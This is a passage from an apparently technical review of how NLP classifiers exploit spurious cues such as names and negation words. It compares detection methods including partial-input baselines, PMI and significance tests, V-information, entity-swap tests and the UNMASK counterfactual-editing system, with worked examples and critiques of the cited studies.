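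A leaked verdict is usually right, so it raises scores on an ordinary test set, but no verdict exists yet when a claim is new, which is when a fact-checker is needed. Glockner and colleagues examined 75 false claims that the two websites had refuted to see how professionals work without one. The fact-checkers found evidence that directly contradicted the claim in only 20 cases. In 49, they had to trace the claim to its source, such as a misread law or a satirical article. The researchers also surveyed ten datasets with real false claims. Each contained leaked evidence, evidence too weak to refute the claims, or both. MultiFC had both.

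Kelk, Basseri and colleagues (2022), in a paper also called *Automatic Fake News Detection*, suspected that the signal came from emotional or sensational writing. They reran the BERT experiment, then tested changes to the texts or the model. The table gives the combined score minus the evidence-only score, so a negative number means BERT still did better without the claim.

| Change | Snopes | PolitiFact |
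|---|---|---|
| None | −0.003 | −0.038 |
| Keep only nouns, verbs and adjectives | +0.046 | −0.022 |
| Remove very common words | +0.043 | −0.023 |
| Both of these | +0.012 | −0.003 |
| Add scores for emotional intensity | +0.038 | −0.015 |

In the rerun without changes, the PolitiFact gap was in the same direction but smaller, 3.8 points instead of 6.7. Kelk and colleagues describe merging the labels into three groups, so the two experiments may not be fully comparable. None of the changes reversed the PolitiFact result. On Snopes, where the gap was already close to zero, several changes made the claim useful.

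Kelk and colleagues take this as support for their suspicion, but their results don't fit it well. If style were the signal, removing it should have hurt the evidence-only model. With only nouns, verbs and adjectives left, that model's score on Snopes fell only from 0.298 to 0.294, while the combined model's rose from 0.295 to 0.340. The last change in the table also adds emotional information rather than removing it. The experiments suggest that simpler texts helped BERT combine its two inputs, but they show little about what it used in the evidence.

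### Finding the cue by counting

A partial-input baseline can establish that names predict the label without identifying which names do. Counting can answer that, with no model at all. Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how common a label is among texts containing the word with how common it is overall:

$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log_2 \frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)} = \log_2 \frac{P(c \mid w)}{P(c)}$$

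A PMI of 0 means the label is as common in examples with the word as it is overall, and a PMI of 1 means it is twice as common. PMI doesn't account for how often the word occurs, so a word that appears only once gets the highest possible score for its label. To prevent this, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count. That works with half a million sentences, but in a corpus of 5,000 headlines the added 100 would far outweigh the actual counts for nearly every name.

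Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a significance test instead. If a word appears in *n* texts, a share *p̂* of which have the label, and the label's expected share is *p*₀, then

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

They set *p*₀ to an equal share for each label, which suits SNLI because its three labels are equally common. For headlines, the emotion's overall share is the better choice.

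Suppose 20% of all headlines in a corpus express anger. A mayor called Denholm appears in 120 headlines, and 42 of them (35%) are angry. Then

$$z = \frac{0.35 - 0.20}{\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8 / 120}} \approx 4.1$$

A footballer called Reyes appears in only four headlines, all of them angry.

| Name | Headlines | Angry | PMI | *z* | Probability of at least this many by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
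| Denholm | 120 | 42 | 0.81 | 4.1 | about 1 in 11,000 |
| Reyes | 4 | 4 | 2.32 | 4.0 | 1 in 625 |

PMI ranks Reyes far above Denholm, although the evidence for Denholm is much stronger. The *z*-statistics are almost equal only because their formula uses an approximation that is inaccurate for tiny samples. The last column uses exact binomial probabilities, which are more reliable for rare names. Of the two names, only Denholm has a probability below 1 in 4,000, the Bonferroni threshold for testing 200 names at the 5% level.

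It helps to decide beforehand what to count. Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI at the 1% level, which requires a *z* of about 5, a threshold Denholm would have missed. They still found many more cues than a ranking by PMI would suggest, including common words such as "for" and "to" that appear only slightly more often with one label.

The *z*-statistic measures the strength of the evidence for a link, so even a weak link can have a high *z* if the word is common. A word that raises the share of anger from 20% to 22% reaches a *z* of 5.5 if it appears in 12,000 headlines. The formula also assumes that headlines are independent, but news headlines aren't. If Denholm's 120 headlines cover only 20 stories, and the six headlines about each story always share an emotion, the effective sample is 20 and *z* falls to 1.7. Counting stories instead of headlines avoids this mistake.

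Román Jaimes proposes a compromise: ranking words by a version of PMI multiplied by the logarithm of how often the word and label occur together. In SNLI, this puts "nobody is" first for contradiction. Multiplying by the plain count puts "in the" first, even though only 42% of the sentences containing it are contradictions. But the compromise still ranks Reyes slightly above Denholm, so it can't replace a significance test.

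All these statistics require a list of features to count, and a cue need not be a word. Ravuru and Srivastava use a language model to write candidate cues as true-or-false tests on the text, then check them causally in a later stage.

### Is every link between a word and a label spurious?

A list of words with high *z*-statistics for anger would include both "Denholm" and "furious". Gardner and colleagues argue that, for tasks meant to test language understanding, all such links between a single word and a label are spurious. In their example, "amazing" usually accompanies praise in film reviews, but it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader judges the whole sentence. A model that relies on that word alone has learned how reviewers tend to write, not how words combine into meaning. Gardner and colleagues accept that the link is useful to someone who only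 wants to classify reviews accurately.

Eisenstein (2022) objects in *Informativeness and Invariance* that this treats very different links between words and labels alike. In "the pizza was amazing", "pizza" and "amazing" may both predict praise. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Links like the one between "pizza" and praise are more likely to break, because reviewers who dislike pizza are easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult.

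He also uses a small artificial grammar to show that it is unrealistic to require that no word predict the label. Its sentences contain a food, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. For none of these parts to predict the label, pizza and sushi must receive equally good reviews, and exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative reviews must contain a negation. Even in such balanced data, removing "not" from a sentence reverses its sentiment, so a word can have a *z* of 0 and still affect the correct label.

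A third position comes from Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*. They think Gardner and colleagues don't go far enough in one respect, since pairs of words can mislead just as single words can. Their example is a training set with four phrases:

| Phrase | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

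Even when each word occurs equally often with both labels, a model can memorise "very good" as positive and then mislabel "not very good". Balancing word pairs as well would require examples with "very good" labelled negative, which would leave the model nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that complete balance is desirable. Readers fill gaps in a text with default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift, and a model could not learn these from a perfectly balanced dataset.

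*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) supports Eisenstein's distinction and adds that features like "amazing" are the more common kind in language tasks.

Eisenstein's test is the most useful of these for deciding whether to hide a span, because it separates "Denholm" from "furious", which no statistic can do. Defaults are harder to classify. For example, "hostage" in an experiencer span predicts fear in most headlines, and a reader would also infer fear from it, even though some hostages are happy because they have just been freed.

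### Measuring a span's information in bits

Counting treats each name separately and ignores the rest of the headline. In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) propose a measure that works with any input and any kind of model. It counts only the information that a chosen family of models, *V*, can use. For example, *V* could be all the classifiers that fine-tuning BERT can produce. Encrypting a text preserves its information in the ordinary mathematical sense, but BERT can no longer use it.

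It requires two fine-tuned models. One, *g′*, learns from the inputs. The other, *g*, learns from empty inputs (∅) and so can learn only how common each label is. For a test text *x* with correct label *y*, the pointwise V-information is

$$\text{PVI}(x \to y) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](y) + \log_2 g'[x](y)$$

Pointwise V-information is the number of bits by which seeing the input raises the log-probability of the correct label. Its average over the test set estimates the V-information of the input.

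To apply this measure to a span, we give *g′* only that span. Suppose a classifier labels headlines as angry or not angry, and the names-only model has learned that 35% of headlines about Denholm are angry, compared with 20% of all headlines. An angry headline about him then gets log₂(0.35/0.20), or 0.81 bits, the same as his PMI. A headline about him that isn't angry gets log₂(0.65/0.80), or −0.30 bits, because his name lowers the probability the model gives to the correct label. The average over his 120 headlines is about 0.09 bits, so his name removes about an eighth of the 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the label without any input.

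A second version measures what the span adds to the rest of the text. *Data Checklist* (2024), which proposes a set of such tests for datasets, uses the term conditional V-information for this kind of quantity. The empty input gives way to the text with the span hidden:

$$\log_2 g_{\text{full}}(y) - \log_2 g_{\text{hidden}}(y)$$

If the full-text model gives the correct emotion a probability of 0.3 and the model with the name hidden gives it 0.6, the name contributes −1 bit, because it halves the probability. A negative average over the test set means that hiding the name helped. This average is the gain from hiding with the sign reversed, measured in bits instead of accuracy. Unlike accuracy, it also reflects headlines on which the name lowered the probability of the correct emotion without changing the model's answer. Sorting the headlines by their individual values shows where the name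 hurt the prediction most.

The measure is sensitive to overconfidence. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models on SNLI for too long, the models' V-information fell well before their accuracy did. If the full-text model overfits more than the model with the span hidden, the span will look harmful even though the overfitting caused the difference. A low value for one headline can also mean that its label is wrong, which is a real possibility here because annotators often disagreed about these headlines.

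In one hate-speech dataset, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that just 50 potentially offensive words held most of the information that BERT could use.

### Cues that need more than one part of the text

Data can contain a shortcut even when a partial-input baseline is weak. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding one code word to each SNLI premise and another to each hypothesis, chosen so that only the combination identified the label. The code words don't help a model that sees only one sentence, but a model that sees both can use them to get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

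SNLI contains a natural example. BERT scored 70.1% with the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it also received the last noun of the premise. Adding that noun corrected 15% of the hypothesis-only model's errors. For instance, the model correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction when given the premise's last noun, "camera", because people in captions usually smile at cameras.

The same could be true of names in headlines. If Denholm's headlines about housing are angry and those about the city's football club are joyful, his name may predict little by itself and still cause errors in a classifier that combines it with a topic. A model can also score low because it failed to learn, as probably happened when Oberländer and her colleagues left only the experiencers visible.

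### Cues that the full model may not use

A strong partial-input baseline shows that a cue exists, but a model trained on the full text may not rely on that cue. Gururangan and colleagues thought that the leading models relied heavily on giveaway words. They divided the SNLI test set into "easy" pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" pairs, which it had labelled incorrectly. The best of three models given both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. However, pairs without giveaway words may also be harder for a model that uses both sentences properly.

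Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested more directly whether models ignore the premise. They took 300 SNLI pairs that a classifier had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone or from simple word patterns, then rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", they moved the girl in the premise from a green field to the Sahara. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would still answer "contradiction".

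RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the ordinary SNLI pairs, had these accuracies on the rewritten ones:

| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is 73%, so RoBERTa usually used the premise even though it could have learned an easier shortcut from the training data. Another 300 examples from a related task gave similar accuracies of 75% and 76%. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input baseline is a reason to suspect that a model might ignore the rest of the input, but doesn't prove that it does.

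These results don't rule out that RoBERTa relies partly on cues in the hypothesis. It scored 91% on the ordinary test set, 18 points higher than on the rewritten pairs, and it misclassified most of the pairs whose label changed from neutral to entailment. Some of the drop may be due to those cues and some to difficult rewrites.

Comparing two overall scores can hide this kind of mixture. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which examines language models that judge why an AI agent failed at a task, recommends counting gains and losses separately. If a names-only classifier gets 38% of headlines right and the full-text model gets 60%, the 22-point difference could be 22 points gained and none lost, or 34 gained and 12 lost. In the second case, the names-only classifier correctly labels 12% of all headlines that the full-text model gets wrong. Neither pattern shows what the full-text model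 would do if only the name changed.

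## Testing whether the trained model relies on the cue

A model trained on whole headlines might not rely on the names, even if the *z*-statistic is high or a names-only classifier performs well. Srikanth and Rudinger compare such a model to a person learning a task from examples that contain giveaways. The person has to use the giveaways if they see nothing else, but may still learn to do the task properly if they see the complete examples.

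Giving the full-text classifier the names alone would not settle whether it relies on them. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that an unchanged answer could mean that the classifier relies on the name, or just that it reacts oddly to such unfamiliar input.

### Swapping the name

A swap test avoids this problem because the input remains a complete text. The investigator replaces the name with another of the same type, runs the trained classifier again, and counts how often its answer changes. With *N* headlines and *K* new names for each, the share of changed predictions is

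$$\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i^{(k)}) \neq f(x_i)\right]$$

where *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the label for headline *i*, *x*ᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the same headline with the *k*-th new name, and the bracket counts as 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they don't.

Swapping names leaves the correct emotion unchanged, so a classifier that ignored names would change none of its answers. In practice almost any edit changes some answers, so the result needs a comparison. If swapping people's names changes 15% of the answers and swapping city names changes 6%, the classifier responds more to people's names than to names in general. Recording which answers were right also shows whether the names helped. If 7% of all answers go from wrong to right and only 4% from right to wrong, the original names were causing more errors than they prevented, as expected if hiding them had raised accuracy.

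Swaps can also test whether a model responds to input it should use. Elazar and colleagues replace one part of a paired input, such as the premise of an inference pair, with the same part from another example. The two sentences are then almost always unrelated, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer. Across ten datasets, reliance on one part of the input depended mainly on the dataset. As the prompt included more worked examples, GPT-3's test accuracy rose but its answers became less sensitive to the swapped part, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model uses the whole text.

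*How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?* (Wang, Hooi and colleagues, 2023) reports a large swap test called ENTRE. A relation extraction classifier identifies how two entities in a sentence are related, for example that one person is the other's child. The test uses the TACRED dataset, whose names are easy to memorise. Only 420 different names appear as the subject of the relation in its 15,509 test examples, and the company ShopperTrak is the subject of 270 of them.

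The test had four steps:

1. Discard the examples in which the entities themselves were wrongly labelled. This left 12,419.
2. Find the examples that the model classifies correctly.
3. In these, replace people with random people and organisations with random organisations, from a list of 902,007 people and 24,933 organisations.
4. Run the model again, and repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 200 times on the examples it still gets right.

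The two main models, LUKE and IRE, were pretrained and then adapted to this task. The scores are micro F1, which pools all examples instead of averaging over the classes.

| Model | Original names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|
| LUKE | 72.7 | 45.0 |
| LUKE, names hidden but types visible | 44.9 | 45.9 |
| IRE | 74.6 | 49.3 |
| IRE, names hidden but types visible | 60.9 | 61.3 |

LUKE's score fell by 38% and IRE's by 34%. (The paper gives LUKE's fall as 44%, which doesn't match its own scores.) The versions with hidden names serve as a control because the swaps didn't change their input. Their scores changed by a point or less, so the large falls come from the new names and not from the discarded examples.

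The falls are still a worst case, because each correct answer had to survive up to 200 swaps, and no wrong answer got a chance to improve. If every swap changed a correct answer only one time in 400, the share changed after 200 rounds would be

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{400}\right)^{200} \approx 0.39$$

A model that depends heavily on names in a third of its answers could therefore score about the same as one that is very slightly sensitive to them in every answer. The average over single random swaps would distinguish the two models, and is the better measure for the emotion headlines.

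Some swaps also removed legitimate evidence. In one sentence, "Kercher's mother, Arline Kercher" testified in court. After the swap changed the two names to Sanju Yadav and Matti Koistinen, LUKE no longer labelled them as parent and child. It should have, because the sentence still contained the word "mother", but the swap had removed their shared surname, which is a reasonable clue to kinship. Giving both people the same new surname would have been a fairer test.

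### Scoring the model where the names mislead

Another way to detect reliance is to score the model on examples where the names alone lead it to the wrong answer. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) did this in *Should We Rely on Entity Mentions for Relation Extraction?* while testing CoRE, a method for correcting a trained model's predictions. They ran the trained model on each test sentence with everything masked except the two names, then kept only the examples it got wrong.

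In one TACRED sentence, for instance, a woman called Bibi refuses demands to convert to Islam. The correct label is "no relation". IRE wrongly predicted "religion" both when given only "Bibi" and "Islam" and when given the whole sentence.

These are the macro F1 scores on all test examples and on the misleading ones. Re-TACRED is a relabelled version of TACRED.

| Model and dataset | All: full text | All: names hidden | Gain | Misleading: full text | Misleading: names hidden | Gain |
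|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUKE, TACRED | 58.8 | 57.9 | −0.9 | 51.9 | 54.5 | **+2.6** |
| IRE, TACRED | 63.1 | 61.4 | −1.7 | 56.4 | 57.3 | **+0.9** |
| LUKE, Re-TACRED | 80.2 | 79.5 | −0.7 | 65.3 | 67.1 | **+1.8** |
| IRE, Re-TACRED | 81.5 | 79.6 | −1.9 | 68.1 | 68.9 | **+0.8** |

In all four cases, hiding the names lowered the score on the full test set but raised it on the misleading examples.

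The sign flips because the full test set mixes two kinds of example. With invented accuracies:

| Examples | Share of test set | Full text | Names hidden | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names suggest the right answer | 70% | 90% | 82% | −8 |
| Names suggest a wrong answer | 30% | 50% | 60% | +10 |
| All | 100% | 78% | 75.4% | −2.6 |

The model relies on names in both rows, but on this test set relying on them helps more often than it hurts. With these accuracies, hiding the names would raise the overall score only if they misled the model in more than 44% of the examples. This could also explain why RoBERTa did not gain from hiding names on the emotion headlines. To check, one could train a names-only classifier and compare RoBERTa's two versions on the headlines that classifier gets wrong.

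The small gains in the CoRE study call for some caution, partly because Wang and colleagues chose the examples using the trained model's own names-only answers. This tends to remove examples that this model gets right, so a second full-text model, trained from a different random start, might also beat the first one on the remaining examples. Scoring such a model would show how much of the gain has nothing to do with hiding names. The paper also doesn't state how many examples remained.

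It is also unclear whether the names were actually hidden from the models. The CoRE study reports a micro F1 of 72.3 for LUKE on TACRED with names hidden. The ENTRE study reports the same score for a version of LUKE that received both entity names and types. Swapping the names lowered that version's score to 61.2, so it must have seen them. With the names actually removed, LUKE scored only 44.9.

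The ENTRE scores provide clearer evidence that the effect of hiding names can change sign. Hiding them lowered IRE's score by 13.7 points on the original examples but raised it by 12.0 points on the swapped ones. This reversal is exaggerated, because the repeated swaps had selected names that misled the model.

The CoRE study also used the names-only predictions to measure reliance on names. Among test examples that IRE had labelled as showing a person's job title, employer or origin, IRE predicted the same label from the names alone more than half of the time. In over 80% of these examples, the original label was among its top two names-only predictions, out of 42 possible labels.

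This is limited evidence of a shortcut. If the second entity is "spokesperson", "job title" is the obvious guess, and the sentence may well support it too. When the names and the context both lead to the same answer, agreement can't show which one the model used. The result also covers only one model and three relations. Masking every word except the entities creates the kind of unfamiliar input that Elazar and colleagues warn about.

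### Editing the cue out of the text

Names are easy to swap because most sentences work with any name. A cue such as negation has no neutral substitute, so a counterfactual edit has to rephrase the text. UNMASK, the system built by Ravuru and Srivastava, automates both the search for cues and the rewriting. In its main experiment, on the inference dataset MultiNLI, it worked as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, read 5,000 training pairs in batches, without their labels, and suggested surface patterns. It wrote each one as a line of code that is true or false for any pair, for instance whether the hypothesis contains "no" or "never". This produced 625 candidates.
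2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked that the code matched its description. After repairs and the removal of duplicates, 172 candidates were left.
3. A program tested the link between each pattern and each label on 70% of the pairs, corrected for the number of comparisons, and repeated the test on the other 30%. The ten highest-scoring cues went forward.
4. For each cue, the program took the pairs that contained it but had a different correct label. It checked whether the classifier chose the cue's label more often on these than on pairs without the cue.
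5. GPT-4o rewrote pairs to remove the cue and keep the label. The code from the first step confirmed that the cue was gone, and Qwen3-32B labelled the new pair without seeing the intended answer.
6. The program measured how the edit shifted the classifier's probability for the cue's label:

$$\Delta p = p(\text{label} \mid \text{edited text}) - p(\text{label} \mid \text{original text})$$

A classifier counted as using the cue if the probability fell by more than three percentage points on average and the fall was significant at the 1% level.

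The fourth step is another way to score the model on examples where the cue misleads. All ten cues passed it for both BERT and RoBERTa, but one then failed the editing test for BERT and four failed it for RoBERTa. A classifier can favour a label when a cue is present because of something else that tends to accompany the cue, and only editing the text can show which of the two it is responding to.

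Each odds ratio in the table is the odds of the label when the cue is present divided by the odds when it is absent. The shifts are for BERT, in percentage points.

| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average shift | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| More than half of the words shared | Entailment | 3.2 | 188 | −13.2 | Yes | Yes |
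| Shared words above 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.1 | 141 | −11.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.6 | 152 | −8.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
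| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.4 | 75 | −6.7 | Yes | No |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none", in the two sentences | Contradiction | 8.1 | 47 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 | No | No |

Many of the ten cues are related. Three concern shared words, six concern negation or absolute terms, and one concerns length. If a pair contained several cues, GPT-4o tried to remove them all at once.

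### The strongest cue in the data

The cue in the last row has the highest odds ratio. Of the pairs containing it, 83% were contradictions, compared with a third of all pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as proof that a model doesn't necessarily use a cue that has a strong association with a label in the data. The principle is right, but this cue is a poor example because only 27 edited pairs were available to test it.

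BERT's average shift of −7.4 points is larger than the shifts for two cues that passed. The effect was 0.32 standard deviations of the pair-to-pair shifts, compared with about 0.28 for negation in the hypothesis, which passed easily because it had 421 pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava put the test's chance of detecting an effect of this size at 34%. That figure fits a 5% significance level, but at the 1% level they actually used, the chance is closer to 15%. Raising it to 80% would take about 120 pairs. It is therefore still unknown whether BERT uses the cue.

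The same caution applies to the three cues that only BERT appeared to use. Ravuru and Srivastava call RoBERTa "immune" to them. The evidence for this is good for the cue with "there" or "is" in the premise, because removing it made almost no difference to RoBERTa. For the other two, the standardised effects were about 0.2, close to the effect of one cue that RoBERTa was counted as using, which was tested on two to three times as many edited pairs.

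RoBERTa's advantage also depended on the task. On the toxicity dataset CivilComments, UNMASK found ten cues, and both models used all of them. Six contained identity terms, such as words for religions or ethnic groups. Removing the religious words lowered the probability of "toxic" by about 43 points in each model. However, GPT-4o usually removed several cues from a comment together, so some of that drop may have come from removing an insult along with the religious words. In a stricter test that removed one cue and left the others in place, BERT still used nine of the ten.

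### What else an edit changes

A shift in probability is evidence of a shortcut only if the edit leaves the correct label unchanged. A reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 preserved the label (49 of 50 for toxicity and 45 of 50 for inference). The five inference failures were borderline cases in which the edit had softened the text, for example by changing "never" to "rarely".

A 10% failure rate in the edits matters because the effects are so small. If a tenth of the edits had turned clear contradictions into neutral pairs, a perfect model's average probability of contradiction would fall by about ten points, which is as large as most of BERT's shifts. The real distortion is probably smaller because the failures were mild. The comparison between BERT and RoBERTa is more reliable because both models were tested on the same edits.

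The original pairs also came from the classifiers' training data. Classifiers are often more confident about texts from their training data, so any rewrite might lower their confidence, even if it keeps the cue. A useful control would edit the same pairs just as heavily but keep the cue, then subtract the resulting change in confidence from the change measured when the cue is removed.

Some edits had the opposite problem and left part of the cue behind. In a pair about temples in Nepal, GPT-4o rewrote a hypothesis containing "neither", "nor" and "no one" to use "cannot" and "unknown" instead. The negation check matches "can't" but not "cannot", so it recorded the negation as removed. If BERT responds to negation in any form, such edits make its reliance on negation look smaller than it is.

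Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge three limits. UNMASK can find only cues that fit in a line of code, which rules out topic and style. Rewriting a text to remove a cue also changes other things in it. Because a rewrite often removes several cues together, they treat the measured shift as an upper bound on what any one cue contributes. Swapping names in headlines avoids most of these difficulties, since a rule for a name is easy to write and a swap changes much less than a rewrite.

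### Why no sentiment cue passed

UNMASK also searched two collections of film reviews and found cues such as "superb" and "terrible". Thirteen of these were common enough to test on BERT, and none passed. The average shift was less than one percentage point in both collections.

Ravuru and Srivastava count this as a success because a sentiment classifier is supposed to use words of praise, so a system that looks for spurious shortcuts shouldn't flag them. But the edits had to keep the review's sentiment, so other favourable wording had to convey it once "superb" was gone. Even a classifier that depends entirely on words of praise would give the same answer before and after. The result therefore shows only that BERT doesn't need "superb" when the rest of the text is equally positive. It doesn't support the appendix's suggestion that BERT has learned to ignore the word.

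That may be good enough for a filter. The edit would flag "Marlow" if the name raised the probability of anger and an equally angry headline about someone else didn't, but it wouldn't flag "furious" if "enraged" worked just as well. However, the filter didn't behave this way on toxicity. Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect there, about 66 points in both models, even though they are good evidence that a comment is toxic. So a person still has to judge whether a flagged cue is relevant to the task.

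The zero also doesn't show whether UNMASK would have caught a real shortcut in these reviews, such as an actor's name that appears only in positive reviews. The audit of 100 edits included none from the reviews, and the experiment used a single training run. Planting a known shortcut and checking whether UNMASK finds it would be a stronger test.

### Word-importance scores

All three tests start from a suspected cue, although UNMASK can also generate candidate cues. Word-importance scores, like the SHAP scores in the study of emotion triggers, seem to be a quicker way to find cues that nobody suspected.

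In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested several such methods on shortcuts they had planted. They inserted made-up words into copies of real texts and set the label according to those words. Classifiers trained on these texts labelled new texts with planted words almost perfectly, while classifiers without that training did no better than chance, which confirmed that the planted words determined the answers. The table shows the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top for short film reviews. The bi-LSTM used GloVe vectors, like the small network in the emotion experiments.

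| Method | Classifier | One word decides | A word counts only beside a second word | The order of two words decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | bi-LSTM | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Size of the gradient | BERT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | bi-LSTM | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Gradient times input | BERT | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| LIME | bi-LSTM | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| LIME | BERT | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

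The gradient measures how much the classifier's output changes when a word's numerical representation changes slightly. A second method multiplies this gradient by the representation itself. LIME repeatedly hides random words and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs.

No method was best for both classifiers. The size of the gradient found nearly all the shortcuts in BERT but only about half of the two-word shortcuts in the bi-LSTM, while gradient times input did much better on the bi-LSTM than on BERT. In the paper's example of a film review, one method ranked "eastwood" as the most important word, two ranked it as the least important, and a fourth ranked it in the middle. The choice of method could therefore change the conclusion about whether the classifier relied on the name.

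The planted words were also easier to detect than real names, because they always determined the label. A name that accompanies anger 60% of the time would produce a weaker signal.

Even a method that ranks words correctly may not help people who don't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this with X-rays and photographs of dogs. They trained image classifiers to rely on a planted signal, such as a hospital tag in the corner, and confirmed the reliance by adding the signal to images of other classes and counting how many switched to the associated class. In a relying model, more than 85% did. (The same check works for text. One would add "Marlow" to headlines that the classifier doesn't consider angry and count how many become angry.)

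The importance maps highlighted the tag when the researchers knew about it and examined images that contained it. But the maps also highlighted the tag in models that didn't rely on it, which would have been a false alarm. When the signal was a blurred background, the maps were unreliable even if the researchers knew to look for it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. None of the three kinds of explanation led participants to clearly reject the faulty classifier unless they were warned about possible spurious signals, and even then only one kind did. That kind tests a concept that the user names in advance. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown signals.

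Both experiments with planted signals suggest using importance scores to choose which cues to test, rather than to prove that the model relies on one. For the headlines, one could score the names with a method that has found planted names in the same kind of classifier, average each name's score over all the headlines that contain it, and then run the swap test on the names with the highest averages.

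## Whether the shortcut persists in stronger fine-tuned models

A stronger model can still use a shortcut found in a small network even if hiding part of the input no longer improves its accuracy. In the emotion experiments, the gain from hiding the experiencers disappeared with RoBERTa, which seems to suggest that a better model would avoid the shortcut but does not prove it.

### How the gain can vanish without the shortcut

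In the earlier worked example, the name had more weight than the context cue, so the prediction followed the name whenever the two conflicted. Now suppose a stronger model reads the context correctly 95% of the time instead of 80%. The weight of the context rises to ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. The name keeps its weight of 2.20 because its link to the labels in the training data is unchanged. In the test data, the name agrees with the label only half the time.

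| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the context | 1.39 | 2.94 |
| Weight of the name | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Accuracy with the full text | 50% | 95% |
| Accuracy with the name hidden | 80% | 95% |
| Gain from hiding | +30 | 0 |
| Probability of anger, angry context and "angry" name | 97% | 99% |
| Probability of anger, same context and "calm" name | 31% | 68% |

In the stronger model the context always outweighs the name, so hiding the name changes none of the labels. But swapping the name moves the probability of anger by 31 points. A swap test that counted only changed labels would miss this, so it helps to record the probabilities as well. Some real headlines express little emotion, such as "Marlow opens new library", and in those the name could still determine the label.

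### A fair comparison

To find out whether a stronger model has lost a shortcut, an investigator can proceed as follows:

1. Give both models the same training, development and test texts, and repeat the experiment on several random splits if the corpus is small.
2. Hide the same words with the same placeholder.
3. Train each model several times in each setting, and choose the training settings separately for each model.
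4. Set a rule in advance for failed runs, such as predicting one class for more than 95% of the development texts. Apply it to every setting and rerun the failures.
5. Calculate the gain from hiding for each model, with an interval for the difference between the two gains.
6. Make the same name swaps in the input of both full-text models and compare how far their predictions move.

The fourth step would probably have caught the RoBERTa runs that scored 5 or 7 with a span hidden. The fifth matters because a gain in one model and none in the other doesn't establish that the models differ. Oberländer and colleagues found a gain of +3 for the bi-LSTM and −1 for RoBERTa. Under the error sizes assumed earlier (two points from the choice of test headlines and a standard deviation of three between runs), the standard error is 2.2 points for the bi-LSTM's ten runs and 2.4 for RoBERTa's five. If these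 errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{2.2^2 + 2.4^2} \approx 3.3$$

The observed difference of four points is only 1.2 times as large, so the two models may have responded to the hiding in the same way. However, both models labelled the same test headlines, so some of the error may cancel out.

### Names and types in relation extraction

A larger experiment from the same year comes closer to this design. In *Learning from Context or Names?*, Peng, Gao and colleagues (2020) trained three models on TACRED, the relation extraction dataset used in the swap tests. The models were a convolutional neural network (CNN), which detects patterns in short sequences of neighbouring words; BERT; and MTB, a BERT with extra pretraining for relation extraction. In that pretraining, MTB learned to judge whether two sentences mentioned the same pair of entities, with many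 of the names replaced by a placeholder.

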